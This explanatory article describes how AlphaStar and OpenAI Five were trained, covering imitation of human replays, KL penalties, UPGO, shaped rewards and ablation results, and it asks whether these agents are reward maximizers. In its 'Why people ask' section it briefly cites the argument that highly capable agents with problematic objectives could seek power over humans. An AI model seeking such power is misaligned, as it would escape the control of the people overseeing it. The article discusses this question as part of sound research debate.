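# How AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were trained: human replays, opponent leagues and shaped rewards

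## What are AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, and what would make them reward maximizers?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are programs that play video games against people. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, and the AI company OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. Both programs learned largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and changes so that actions that score well become more likely. Both reached top human level in 2019, and people have since cited them as proof of what reinforcement learning can do at scale.

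Both programs learned from more than wins and losses. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players, stayed close to their style of play during later training, and played opponents chosen by a designed matchmaking scheme. OpenAI Five received reward for gold, kills and destroyed towers as well as for victories. To call these agents reward maximizers, one therefore has to specify which reward and define "maximizer".

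### The two games

StarCraft II, made by Blizzard Entertainment, is a real-time war game, usually played between two players. Each player takes one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which differ in their units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to build an army, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Players see enemy units only where their own units can see them, so scouting matters. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put the number of choices open to AlphaStar at each step at about 10²⁶, because a single action combines a type of command, any subset of the agent's units to carry it out, a target, and when the agent will next look at the game. A game lasts roughly ten minutes and involves thousands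 of these actions.

In Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, two teams of five play against each other. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the other team's base. Heroes grow stronger by buying items with gold, much of which they get from weak computer-controlled soldiers that march across the map. As in StarCraft II, much of the map stays hidden. OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network, one for each hero, and chose an action on every fourth frame of the game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) puts this at about 20,000 steps in a 45-minute game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. At each step, OpenAI Five chose from far fewer actions than AlphaStar did, between 8,000 and 80,000 on average, depending on the hero.

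AlphaStar played anonymously on Blizzard's online matchmaking service and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Its ratings put it above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked players.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match on 13 April 2019. No AI system had beaten the world champions of an esport before.

### How reward changes a policy

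Each program plays using a policy, a function that turns what the agent has observed so far into a probability for each action it could take next. In both systems the policy is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on many millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The program picks an action at random according to these probabilities, then repeats the process with each new observation.

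Reward is the number that training uses to strengthen or weaken the actions that led to it. AlphaStar's main reward arrived only at the end of a game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. What counts for any single action is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. DeepMind did not discount the result of a game (γ = 1), so if we count only that result, every action in a won game has a return of +1, including the mistakes. OpenAI did discount rewards, and with γ at 0.9993 per step, one of the values it used, a reward three minutes away keeps about 39 per cent of its weight.

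Policy-gradient learning, the method behind both agents, uses returns to adjust the parameters. A toy case shows the whole mechanism. Suppose a policy has two actions, attack and retreat, and stores one number for each. The probability of attacking is e^A / (e^A + e^R), where A and R are the two stored numbers. Both start at 0, so the policy attacks half the time. In its first game it attacks and wins, for a return of +1. The rule then raises A by

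step size × return × (1 − probability of attacking)

and lowers R by

step size × return × probability of retreating.

With a step size of 0.4, A rises to 0.2 and R falls to −0.2, so the policy now attacks about 60 per cent of the time. If the attack had lost, the return of −1 would have lowered this to about 40 per cent. Training AlphaStar and OpenAI Five applies the same kind of update to all the policy's parameters at once, over an enormous number of game steps.

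Returns are a noisy measure of how good an action was, since the agent may have been winning anyway. Training therefore also fits a value function, which predicts the return from the current situation, and strengthens an action only to the extent that the return exceeds the prediction. If the value function in the toy case had predicted +0.8, the win would exceed the prediction by 0.2, and the probability of attacking would rise to 52 per cent instead of 60. OpenAI Five used a common algorithm of this kind, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which restrains how far one update can move the policy. AlphaStar used a related algorithm that corrects for learning from games played by slightly older versions of the policy.

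The value function is a training aid. AlphaStar's even took in the opponent's observations, which the policy never received, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the agent does not need it in order to play. The component whose explicit job was to forecast winning thus had no part in choosing AlphaStar's moves against people. (In OpenAI Five the policy and the value function shared most of one network, so there the separation is less clean.)

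In self-play, an agent trains against its own current policy, so its opponent is always equally strong. OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its training games this way and the rest against its past versions. AlphaStar mixed self-play with games against a league of other agents.

### Three meanings of "reward maximizer"

In the weakest sense, a reward maximizer is an agent that was trained on reward. This depends only on the training program, so we can check it by looking for reward in the objective. Both agents qualify, but AlphaStar's objective was a weighted sum that combined winning with a pseudo-reward for following strategies taken from human games, a penalty for moving away from the policy learned from human play, and a term that favoured varied actions. Training optimized the whole sum, so a change that helped the agent win could still lower the total if it made the play too unlike a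 human's. OpenAI Five's objective was closer to reward alone, with a similar bonus for variety.

A stronger meaning is that the agent's behaviour earns close to the best possible reward. This can be tested by looking for another policy that earns clearly more against the same opponents. OpenAI ran a similar test when it trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of its training environment. Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five could expect to win only half its games against an exact copy of itself, so at least against that opponent, it was far below what a policy could achieve, even though it had beaten the world champions. AlphaStar has no equivalent of Rerun, but it lost 29 of its final 90 rated games against people, which suggests that it could have scored higher too.

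Whether these systems are reward maximizers can also depend on which reward one measures. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help to get it. OpenAI Five's shaped reward, which includes points for gold and towers, is such a mixture. While debugging, a member of OpenAI's team found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero produced an agent that won about 55 per cent of its games against the unmodified one, while the shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues think training had missed this improvement because it raised the win rate but barely changed the shaped reward, which training was optimizing.

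In the strongest sense, a reward maximizer is an agent whose network represents reward, or winning, and selects actions for the sake of it. One can test for this by separating reward from the things that usually came with it in training and seeing which of them the agent follows. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a version of this test in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If such an agent were rewarded for eating pizza, it would take the reward and leave the pizza. Turner's definition is somewhat looser than the one used here because it concerns only the agent's choices and does not require the agent to represent reward explicitly.

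Nobody appears to have run a clean test of this kind on either agent, and ordinary games are a poor substitute. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the intentions of such agents are often hard to infer. When OpenAI Five attacks a tower, it may be following a plan to destroy it or just dealing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. They trained small additional networks to extract forecasts from the agent's internal state, including its probability of winning. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, which is decent evidence that the network contained this information, but doesn't show whether the agent's actions depended on it.

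The toy policy shows how little follows from training on reward. Say that attacking always wins. After one update the policy attacks 60 per cent of the time. It was trained on reward, yet a policy that always attacked would earn more. It also consists of two numbers, and neither of them stands for reward or for winning. If someone now stops the training and changes the game so that only retreating wins, the policy will go on attacking 60 per cent of the time, for ever. More training before the change would have brought it to 99.9 per cent and so to nearly the best possible score, still with nothing inside that could count as pursuing anything. (The reverse combination is familiar too: a beginner at chess who badly wants to win, and loses.)

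Something similar happened in Dota 2. Roshan is a powerful neutral creature that stays at a fixed spot on the map and drops a valuable item when it dies, and OpenAI's shaped reward gave points for gaining that item. Early in training, the agents were too weak to kill Roshan, and by the time they were stronger they had already learned never to go near it. To address this, OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in training games, sometimes very little, so that the agents could discover that they could kill it. Training on reward had therefore produced a behavior that earned less than the best available reward. It is less clear whether this is also evidence against the agents pursuing reward internally, because an agent that did so but wrongly believed Roshan was unbeatable would have stayed away too.

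### Why people ask

Interest in whether AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are reward maximizers comes mostly from arguments about much more capable systems. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* presents reinforcement learning as part of a leading route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and uses it to introduce the worry about controlling future AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the core of that worry: agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans as a means to their objectives, if those objectives were problematic. This argument applies only to agents that have objectives and act on them. Applying it to agents trained on reward means also assuming that such training tends to produce internal pursuit of reward or of some other goal.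 AlphaStar and OpenAI Five look like natural evidence for that assumption because reinforcement learning took them to the top of difficult games.

Turner denies that trained agents will end up pursuing reward. He limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world to plan with. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were both trained with methods of this kind, so his claim covers them. The pseudonymous writer Gwern has argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to that exchange, asks for proofs or experiments that would settle which algorithms this is true of. Part of the disagreement may come from conflating two processes. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the process that shapes an agent during training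 from the agent's own selection of actions, and observes that only the second continues once training stops. The versions of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five that played the matches above were fixed snapshots, so reward was no longer changing them.

AlphaStar also comes up in a related dispute over how far reinforcement learning can go. The forum post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* credits DeepMind with getting the method to work in such a vast game, but finds the result less impressive than it sounds. In the discussion under the post, some doubted that such training could ever produce causal reasoning. One commenter replied that causal reasoning is just another type of computation, which a search guided by reward could eventually find, though it would take a lot of resources. The same presumably holds for pursuing a goal. The policy-gradient rule allows a network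 to come to represent victory and plan for it but doesn't require this, so whether it happened depends on these particular agents and everything besides reward that went into them.

| Ingredient | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Human replays | 971,000 games, used to train the starting policy | None for the policy; human purchase data helped to vary the items in training games |
| KL penalty (a cost for moving away from the policy learned from humans) | Yes, throughout reinforcement learning | No |
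| League of separately trained opponents | Yes | No; current and past versions of itself |
| Shaped reward | No points for gold or kills; win or loss, plus a pseudo-reward for following human strategies | Yes: gold, kills, towers and more, as well as winning |
| Team spirit (the share of each hero's reward replaced by the team average) | Does not apply, with one player a side | Yes, raised from 0.3 to 1.0 during training |
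| Scripted parts | None for game decisions; a separate layer capped the rate of actions | Item purchases, order of learning abilities, choice of items to keep at hand, the courier that delivers items |

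## How did AlphaStar learn from human replays?

DeepMind gave AlphaStar human games to learn from because reinforcement learning alone had made almost no progress in StarCraft II. In 2017 DeepMind and Blizzard released software that lets researchers train agents in the game. The accompanying paper, *StarCraft II* (2017), reported that standard agents trained without human data could not beat the game's easiest built-in computer opponents, even when Blizzard's in-game score gave them a reward at every step.

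Learning StarCraft by trial and error is difficult partly because many strategies pay off only when they are complete. AlphaStar developer David Choi gives the example of the Banshee in his 2020 thesis, *AlphaStar*. This Terran aircraft can turn invisible and harass an opponent who lacks the right defences. To profit from it, a player has to scout the opponent, put up the buildings that produce Banshees, research the cloaking technology, and then cloak and retreat at the right moments. Choi points out that doing this with any part missing is worse than not trying. An agent that varies its play at random will nearly always try an incomplete version, lose, and become less likely to build Banshees at all. Human replays show the complete version step by step.

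### Predicting what a human would do next

DeepMind used 971,000 replays from a public, anonymized collection. The players all had a matchmaking rating (MMR), Blizzard's measure of skill, above 3,500, which put them in the top 22 per cent. DeepMind trained one network for each of the three races to predict a player's next action from everything the player had seen and done so far.

An action in StarCraft II has several parts, and the network predicts them one after another, taking the earlier parts into account. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small-scale version of the system, rebuilt from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode. This version splits an action into the type of command, a delay, whether the command joins a queue, the units that carry it out, and a target, which is either a unit or a place on the map. Training adds up the errors on all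 the parts. The error on each part is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to what the human did.

Suppose a player orders a worker to build a gateway, a Protoss building that produces troops. The network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the command, 0.25 to the timing, 0.8 to that worker and 0.1 to that location. The action's probability is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the error is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. Training changes the parameters to make this action more probable in this situation. The calculation uses no reward, so this happens whether or not building the gateway was a good idea.

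DeepMind partly made up for this through its choice of data. After the first round, it trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In games of Protoss against Protoss, this raised the win rate against the "elite" built-in opponent from 87 to 96 per cent. Training only on wins is a crude way of adding reward to imitation, and the network still copies the winners' mistakes. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) also found that the selection of games mattered in *TStarBot-X*, a similar project at the Chinese company Tencent. Their Zerg network learned from about 310,000 replays and beat the elite opponent 90 per cent of the time when training weighted the replays unequally, but only 68 per cent without weighting.

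When DeepMind entered the supervised policies on Blizzard's matchmaking service, they reached ratings of 3,947 for Terran, 3,607 for Protoss and 3,544 for Zerg. On average, this put them above 84 per cent of players. These ratings were barely above the cut-off for the first batch of replays and far below the 6,200 of the players whose wins the policies were trained on last. One likely reason is that a small mistake takes the network into a position that strong players seldom reach, where the replays offer little guidance, so another mistake becomes more likely.

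This problem could have been much worse, since a game involves thousands of decisions. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, which discusses an earlier version of the agent, Irpan (2019) says he had assumed that overcoming the problem would take more human games than Blizzard could provide, and was surprised to be wrong. He guessed that imitation is a stronger method than its known faults suggest, because better data collection can compensate for many of them.

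Strength was not the main aim of this stage anyway. Vinyals and colleagues wanted a varied policy, and the supervised agents could build every unit in the game and played differently from one game to the next. That variety was the starting point for everything later: as Google DeepMind (2019) notes, the league began only with agents trained by supervised learning. (Some of its members also went back to the supervised policy from time to time.)

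DeepMind had used a similar method to train AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. AlphaGo first learned from 160,000 games by strong human players, then improved by playing against its own past versions (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *AI in Human-computer Gaming*). A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, whereas AlphaStar kept using human data after the imitation stage had ended.

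### Following a human strategy

One of these later uses depended on the strategy statistic z, a summary of a single human game that the network received as an extra input. The first part of z is the build order, which lists in sequence the first 20 units and buildings the player constructed. The second part records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game.

Because the second part covers the entire game, z contains information about what the player was going to do later, which helps with imitation. Two Protoss players may have identical bases after three minutes, even though one is about to build aircraft and the other ground troops. A network without z can only divide its prediction between the two plans, whereas a network with z can learn what players do under each plan. DeepMind set z to zero in 10 per cent of the supervised training, so the same network also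 learned to play without being given a plan.

During reinforcement learning, z became something to follow. Training drew a z at random from the human data and gave the main agents, the ones that DeepMind later tested against people, pseudo-rewards for matching it. For the build order, the measure was edit distance: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into another. With the build order cut to five Protoss buildings, a case might look like this:

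- z: pylon, gateway, assimilator, cybernetics core, nexus
- agent: pylon, gateway, gateway, assimilator, cybernetics core

Inserting a second gateway into the first list and deleting the nexus makes the lists identical, so the edit distance is 2. Comparing the lists position by position would give three mismatches, because the extra gateway pushes everything after it back by one place. Edit distance therefore gives a smaller penalty to an agent that follows the right sequence with an interruption.

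For the second part of z, DeepMind used Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ. If the human game contained stalkers and void rays, and the agent built stalkers and colossi, the distance is 2 because the void rays are missing and the colossi are extra.

Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25 per cent. Vinyals and colleagues do not explain this figure, but a plausible reason is that constant pressure to match one human game would have kept the agents following that game's plan even when it was losing. In other training games, the agents had no z and could choose their own strategy.

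The agents that played against people on the matchmaking service ran without a z. So when AlphaStar opened a rated game with a familiar human build order, the opening came from tendencies it had learned in training, not from an instruction or a pseudo-reward. DeepMind did use z to steer the opponents it trained to test the league. It trained them on hand-picked values of z, including one for a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player attacks early by building defensive turrets near the enemy's base.

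### The full training loss

Reinforcement learning adjusted AlphaStar's parameters to reduce a single number, the loss. Leaving out some of the weights, it has this form:

loss = L(win) + L(build order) + L(statistics) + β · KL − η · entropy

L(win) is the loss for the match result, with its undiscounted reward of +1, 0 or −1. The next two terms are for the pseudo-rewards, and each type had its own value function to predict it. KL measures how far the current policy's action probabilities have moved from the supervised policy's, and β sets how heavily that shift is penalized. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. It enters with a minus sign, so more varied play lowers the loss.

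V-trace is AlphaStar's correction for learning from games that slightly older versions of the policy played. It weights each recorded action by

ρ = min(1, current probability of the action ÷ its probability when the agent took it)

If the older policy attacked with probability 0.5 and the current one would do so with probability 0.1, V-trace gives the action a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the probabilities are reversed, the ratio is 5, and V-trace caps the weight at 1 so that no single action dominates an update. V-trace multiplies these weights across successive steps when it uses later events to judge an early action. Because each step offers so many possible actions, two versions of a policy rarely agree for long, and the product soon shrinks to almost zero. DeepMind reduced this problem by correcting the command type, the timing and the remaining parts of each action separately, as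 if they were independent.

DeepMind trained the value function with a simpler method, TD(λ), which moves each prediction towards a blend of the rewards that followed and the value function's own later predictions, with λ setting the proportions. DeepMind did not correct for old data here, accepting some bias in return for less noise.

It also added a method of its own, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), which changes the return that training uses to judge an action:

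- if the next action was at least as good as expected, Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁
- otherwise, Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the value function's prediction for the situation that follows. UPGO adds up the actual rewards while the agent plays well, but uses the prediction in place of the remaining rewards once a move is worse than expected.

Suppose the value function predicts 0 before an attack, 0.3 after it, and 0.6 after the following move. Then the agent blunders, the prediction drops to −0.5, and the agent eventually loses. The plain return for the attack is −1, so ordinary training would make the attack less likely. UPGO stops at the blunder and gives the attack a return of 0.6, which makes it more likely. The blunder gets a return of −0.5, below the predicted 0.6, so training still discourages it.

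Vinyals and colleagues compare UPGO to self-imitation learning, and the mathematics supports the comparison. Supervised training raises the log-probability of actions from human games. UPGO does the same with actions from the agent's own games, so the agent's better play takes the role of the human demonstrations. It raises an action's log-probability in proportion to how far the return exceeded the prediction, and lowers it where the return fell short.

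UPGO also departs from rewarding actions strictly for their results. In the example, it credits the attack with the good move that came next and ignores the blunder, even if attacks of this kind often end in blunders. DeepMind presumably accepted this optimism because it worked. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained with V-trace alone won 49 per cent of their games on average. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73 per cent, and adding UPGO raised it to 82 per cent.

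### What the KL penalty does

In its standard form, the KL divergence of a policy π from the supervised policy π₀ is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / π₀(a))

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π favours actions that π₀ considers unlikely.

To see the effect, take a single choice in which each action a has an expected reward r(a). The policy should maximize expected reward minus the penalty:

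J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Now define another policy by multiplying the supervised probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β · log(π\*(a)/π₀(a)) + β · log Z. Putting this into J makes the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

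The first term does not depend on π. The second is best when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. So the best policy under the penalty is the supervised policy reweighted by exp(reward/β).

In a hypothetical example, human players open with an early rush in 1 per cent of games and a standard opening in the other 99 per cent. Against the current opponents, the rush earns 0.4 more reward on average than the standard opening. If a win earns +1, a loss earns −1 and there are no draws, the rush's win rate is 20 percentage points higher, so an agent that maximized reward alone would always rush.

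With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of the rush by e⁴, or about 55. This gives the rush a weight of 0.55 against 0.99 for the standard opening, so the best policy rushes about 36 per cent of the time. Always rushing would gain 0.4 in reward but incur a penalty of 0.46, so the agent would do better by playing exactly like a human. With β at 0.05, the factor is e⁸, or about 2,981, and the best policy rushes 97 per cent of the time.

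If the supervised policy never plays an opening, that opening's probability stays at zero however good it is, because any factor times zero is zero. In practice, a network of this kind gives every permitted action at least a tiny probability. But an opening with a prior probability of one in a million and the same advantage of 0.4 would still reach only 0.3 per cent, even at the lower β.

The penalty therefore slows the agent's departure from human play and also changes which policy is best. At β = 0.1, the best policy in the example gets about 0.14 of the extra 0.4 available from always rushing.

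Liu and colleagues criticize AlphaStar's heavy use of human data, arguing that it makes the system more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. DeepMind wanted the human data partly to help exploration. Both can be right, because the penalty for departing from human play keeps rare human strategies such as the Banshee attack in use but makes it harder to find strategies that humans don't use.

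There is limited evidence of the restraining effect. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) reports that, of three small StarCraft II agents, the one trained without a KL penalty developed the most unusual strategy, and presumes that the missing penalty was the reason. AlphaStar could select any set of units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can. Vinyals and colleagues observe that it did not seem to exploit this ability and attribute this to the human prior.

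AlphaStar used the supervised policy as a reference only during training. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) instead describes using a KL term to pull a program towards human play while it searches for its next move. AlphaStar did not do this during matches, so any remaining resemblance to human play had to come from the trained network.

### The direction of the penalty and the length of the game

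KL divergence is not symmetrical. KL(π, π₀) averages over the actions that the current policy takes, while KL(π₀, π) averages over those that the supervised policy would take. The exponential formula holds only for the first. With the second, the best policy is

π(a) = β · π₀(a) / (λ − r(a))

for every action that the supervised policy might take, where λ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Working the same example with both versions gives quite different results:

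| Opening worth 0.4 more than the standard one | β | Share under KL(π, π₀) | Share under KL(π₀, π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans play it in 1% of games | 0.1 | 36% | 75% |
| Humans play it in 1% of games | 0.05 | 97% | 88% |
| Humans never play it | 0.1 | 0% | 75% |
| Humans never play it | 0.05 | 0% | 88% |

The second version penalizes the agent for dropping things that humans do, but barely for adding something new. If the agent discovers an opening that no human has played, it can come to use it in most games, but the standard opening never disappears.

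How tightly human play confined AlphaStar depends partly on which direction of the KL divergence it used. The Methods section by Vinyals and colleagues mentions only the KL divergence "between the supervised and current policy", which fits either direction. Elsewhere they call the technique distillation towards an imitation policy. In distillation, one network learns to copy another's output probabilities, usually with a loss that averages over the teacher's probabilities. Here the teacher is the supervised policy, which weakly suggests KL(π₀, π). RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that the direction depends on where the samples come from. AlphaStar's situations came from the agent's own games, but the penalty in each situation could have averaged over either policy's actions. The exponential formula is therefore not enough to conclude that AlphaStar could not adopt an opening unknown to humans.

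The derivation also treats the opening as one choice, whereas AlphaStar's penalty applied at every step of a long game. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the exponential formula for whole sequences of steps, where the reward is the total for the sequence and π₀ gives the probability of the entire sequence. This probability can be very small for a plan that needs many unusual decisions. If human players take each of ten necessary steps half the time, they complete the plan in about one game in a thousand. With an advantage of 0.4 and β at 0.1, the best policy would play it in about 5 per cent of games, compared with 36 per cent for the rush when it was treated as a single choice.

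This result doesn't apply exactly to AlphaStar, even if DeepMind used KL(π, π₀). An agent controls its own actions but not its opponent's, so it can't freely reweight whole games. The formula can instead apply to each decision, with the reward replaced by the expected value of everything that follows, including later penalties.

AlphaStar seems to have departed from this version as well. Vinyals and colleagues describe the KL term as a separate part of the loss, not a deduction from the reward. Such a term pulls the agent's probabilities in each situation towards the human ones, but it doesn't discourage an early decision for leading to situations where the agent will later have to depart from human play. The exponential formula therefore describes AlphaStar at best one decision at a time, with the expected return from ordinary rewards in the exponent. The entropy term, the pseudo-rewards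 and UPGO all shift the result further. I would trust the formula to describe the general trade-off between reward and familiarity, but not to predict how often AlphaStar would play a given opening.

### Penalized training as Bayesian inference

The exponential formula has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of new evidence and rescales the result to give the posterior. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, work this out for language models, which developers often train with this type of penalty. The prior is the policy before reinforcement learning. The evidence is a hypothetical observation that the behaviour was optimal, and its likelihood is proportional to exp(reward/β). The policy that maximizes the penalized reward is exactly the posterior.

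In the rush example, the prior odds of a rush are 1 to 99. At β = 0.1, the observation that the play was optimal is 55 times as likely if the player rushed, so the odds become 55 to 99, the same 36 per cent probability as before. A lower β means treating the reward as stronger evidence.

Training only approximates this update. It adjusts a network step by step to bring its policy closer to the posterior, a technique known as variational inference. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that the penalty measures the policy's divergence from the prior, while the objective as a whole measures its divergence from the posterior, as in the last line of the derivation above.

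*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the equivalence holds as training converges, and that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. That observation concerns language models and may not carry over to a league of StarCraft agents trained for 44 days.

The Bayesian reading suggests that human games supplied the range of things AlphaStar might do, and that reward changed how often it did them. On this view, the ideal result of training is human play conditioned on being good play, so calling the resulting policy a reward maximizer seems misleading. The same policy can also be described as exactly maximizing an objective that includes a penalty. Both descriptions are mathematically valid because they are two ways of writing the same equation.

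They agree that the best policy under the penalty is generally not the one that wins most often. Neither establishes whether the network represents reward, because it could score well without doing so, like the toy policy that learned to attack.

The analogy is also looser for AlphaStar than for a language model with a fixed reward function, because the reward for a strategy such as a rush depends on the opponent. As opponents learned to defend against the rush, an opening that had looked strong could become weak, and the posterior that training was approaching changed as well.

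## How much of AlphaStar's strength depended on human data?

To measure what the human games contributed, DeepMind trained several versions of AlphaStar with different amounts of human data. The version that used none ended with a lower rating than Blizzard's "very easy" computer opponent. Another version started as a copy of the supervised policy but improved only slightly when further training let it drift away from human play. Most of the improvement came when training also kept the agent close to human play.

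### Training without the human games

These experiments were ablations, which remove one component of a system to see what it contributed, and they were much smaller than the main training run. All the versions played Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction, and reinforcement learning lasted 10¹⁰ steps. At the speed Vinyals and colleagues give for each agent, about 50,000 steps a second, this takes a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the agents that reached Grandmaster. DeepMind also left out the exploiters, the league members trained to find weaknesses in the others. Each version practised only against itself, half the time against its current policy and half the time against past ones.

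DeepMind then estimated each version's rating from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents. Seventeen of the agents followed hand-picked strategies such as the cannon rush, and another 40 came from the early stages of the full league. The ratings use Elo, the system used in chess, where only the differences between ratings are meaningful. DeepMind gave a rating of zero to a bot that never acts.

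| Agent | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" bot | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" bot | 603 |
| Supervised policy, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the supervised policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and the human strategies z | 1,540 |

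Without human data, the agent rated 269 points below the very easy bot, the weakest scripted opponent in the table. It had learned something, since it rated higher than a bot that stands still. The supervised policy, which was trained without any reward, rated 787 points higher than this agent.

Without a KL penalty for diverging from the supervised policy, which was trained on human replays, reinforcement learning improved on that policy by only 84 Elo points. With the penalty, the same number of training steps added 464 points. Also giving the agent human strategies to follow raised the gain to 604 points.

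The KL penalty made the agent stronger in the ablation, even though the best policy under such a penalty generally wins less often than the best policy without one. That mathematical result assumes fixed opponents and enough training to find the best policy, whereas the ablation tested agents after two days of training, against opponents they hadn't practised with.

A likely explanation is that an agent without the penalty settles on whatever beats its own recent copies and loses the ability to play any other way. The penalty keeps other human strategies in its play, where training can improve them. Because the agent's opponents are copies of itself, they keep using those strategies too. Vinyals and colleagues give a similar reason for using human data. They wanted the agent to keep exploring many styles of play throughout training and to be robust against what people were likely to do.

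The choice of test agents probably also biased the comparison towards versions trained on human data. The test agents had all started from the supervised policy, so an agent with a strong but unfamiliar style would have faced only opponents that had first learned from human replays. But this bias can't explain away the result for the version without human data, because Blizzard's scripted bots hadn't learned from replays either and still rated higher.

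DeepMind added the components in only one order, so the 140 points are what z contributed on top of the KL penalty. Without the penalty, z might have contributed much more or much less. Removing human data also changed the opponents, because each version trained against itself. An agent that learned from scratch might have done better if it had trained against opponents that already knew how to play.

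It would be natural to convert these gaps into win rates, but there is a problem with the formula. Vinyals and colleagues print the probability that the higher-rated agent wins as

1 / (1 + e^(−d/400))

where d is its lead in points. Chess uses the same formula with 10 in place of e. A lead of 84 points means winning 55 per cent of games by the printed formula and 62 per cent by the chess one.

The supervised policy's results can be used to check the printed formula. The policy rated 333 points above the elite bot, which implies a win rate against that bot of 70 per cent under the printed formula and 87 per cent under the chess formula. In Protoss against Protoss, it actually beat the bot in 87 per cent of games before the extra training on strong players' wins and 96 per cent after it. Only the chess formula matches either figure, so a misprint is plausible. But Vinyals and colleagues don't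 specify which of the two supervised policies they rated, so it is best to leave the rating gaps in points.

### Ratings against people

The ablation versions never played people, but DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Blizzard's matchmaking service at three stages of the main run. The supervised policies averaged 3,699 on Blizzard's rating scale, above 84 per cent of players. After 27 days of league training, the agents were in the top 0.5 per cent. After 44 days, they reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which on average put them in the top 0.15 per cent.

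Reinforcement learning therefore added about 2,350 rating points on average. Under Blizzard's model for predicting results from ratings, an agent with that lead would win practically every game. AlphaStar needed human data, but imitating people had produced a far weaker player than the final one.

AlphaStar's ratings can't show what percentage of its strength came from imitation, because neither rating scale has a meaningful zero. The supervised policies' average of 3,699 is 61 per cent of the final average of about 6,053. In the ablation, the supervised policy's 936 points are also 61 per cent of the full version's 1,540, but the match is a coincidence. DeepMind set the zero of its test scale at the motionless bot. If it had used the very easy bot instead, the second figure would have been 46 per cent, and with the elite bot at zero it would have been 36 per cent.

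A better scale wouldn't solve the problem, because the ingredients depend on each other. Reinforcement learning added 84 points or 604, depending on how much human data accompanied it. The KL penalty and the pseudo-rewards for following z operate only during reinforcement learning, so they would have added nothing without it. The 520 points that the penalty and z added therefore can't be meaningfully divided between imitation and reward.

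The effect of human data is even harder to isolate in the main run. The whole league started from supervised policies trained on human replays, so human data also shaped the opponents AlphaStar trained against.

### Human games and reward, without practice

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind later trained agents only on human games, about 1.4 million of them, without letting the agents play any games of their own during training. Some agents only imitated the human players. Others used offline reinforcement learning, which uses the results of recorded games to work out which of the players' actions were worth repeating.

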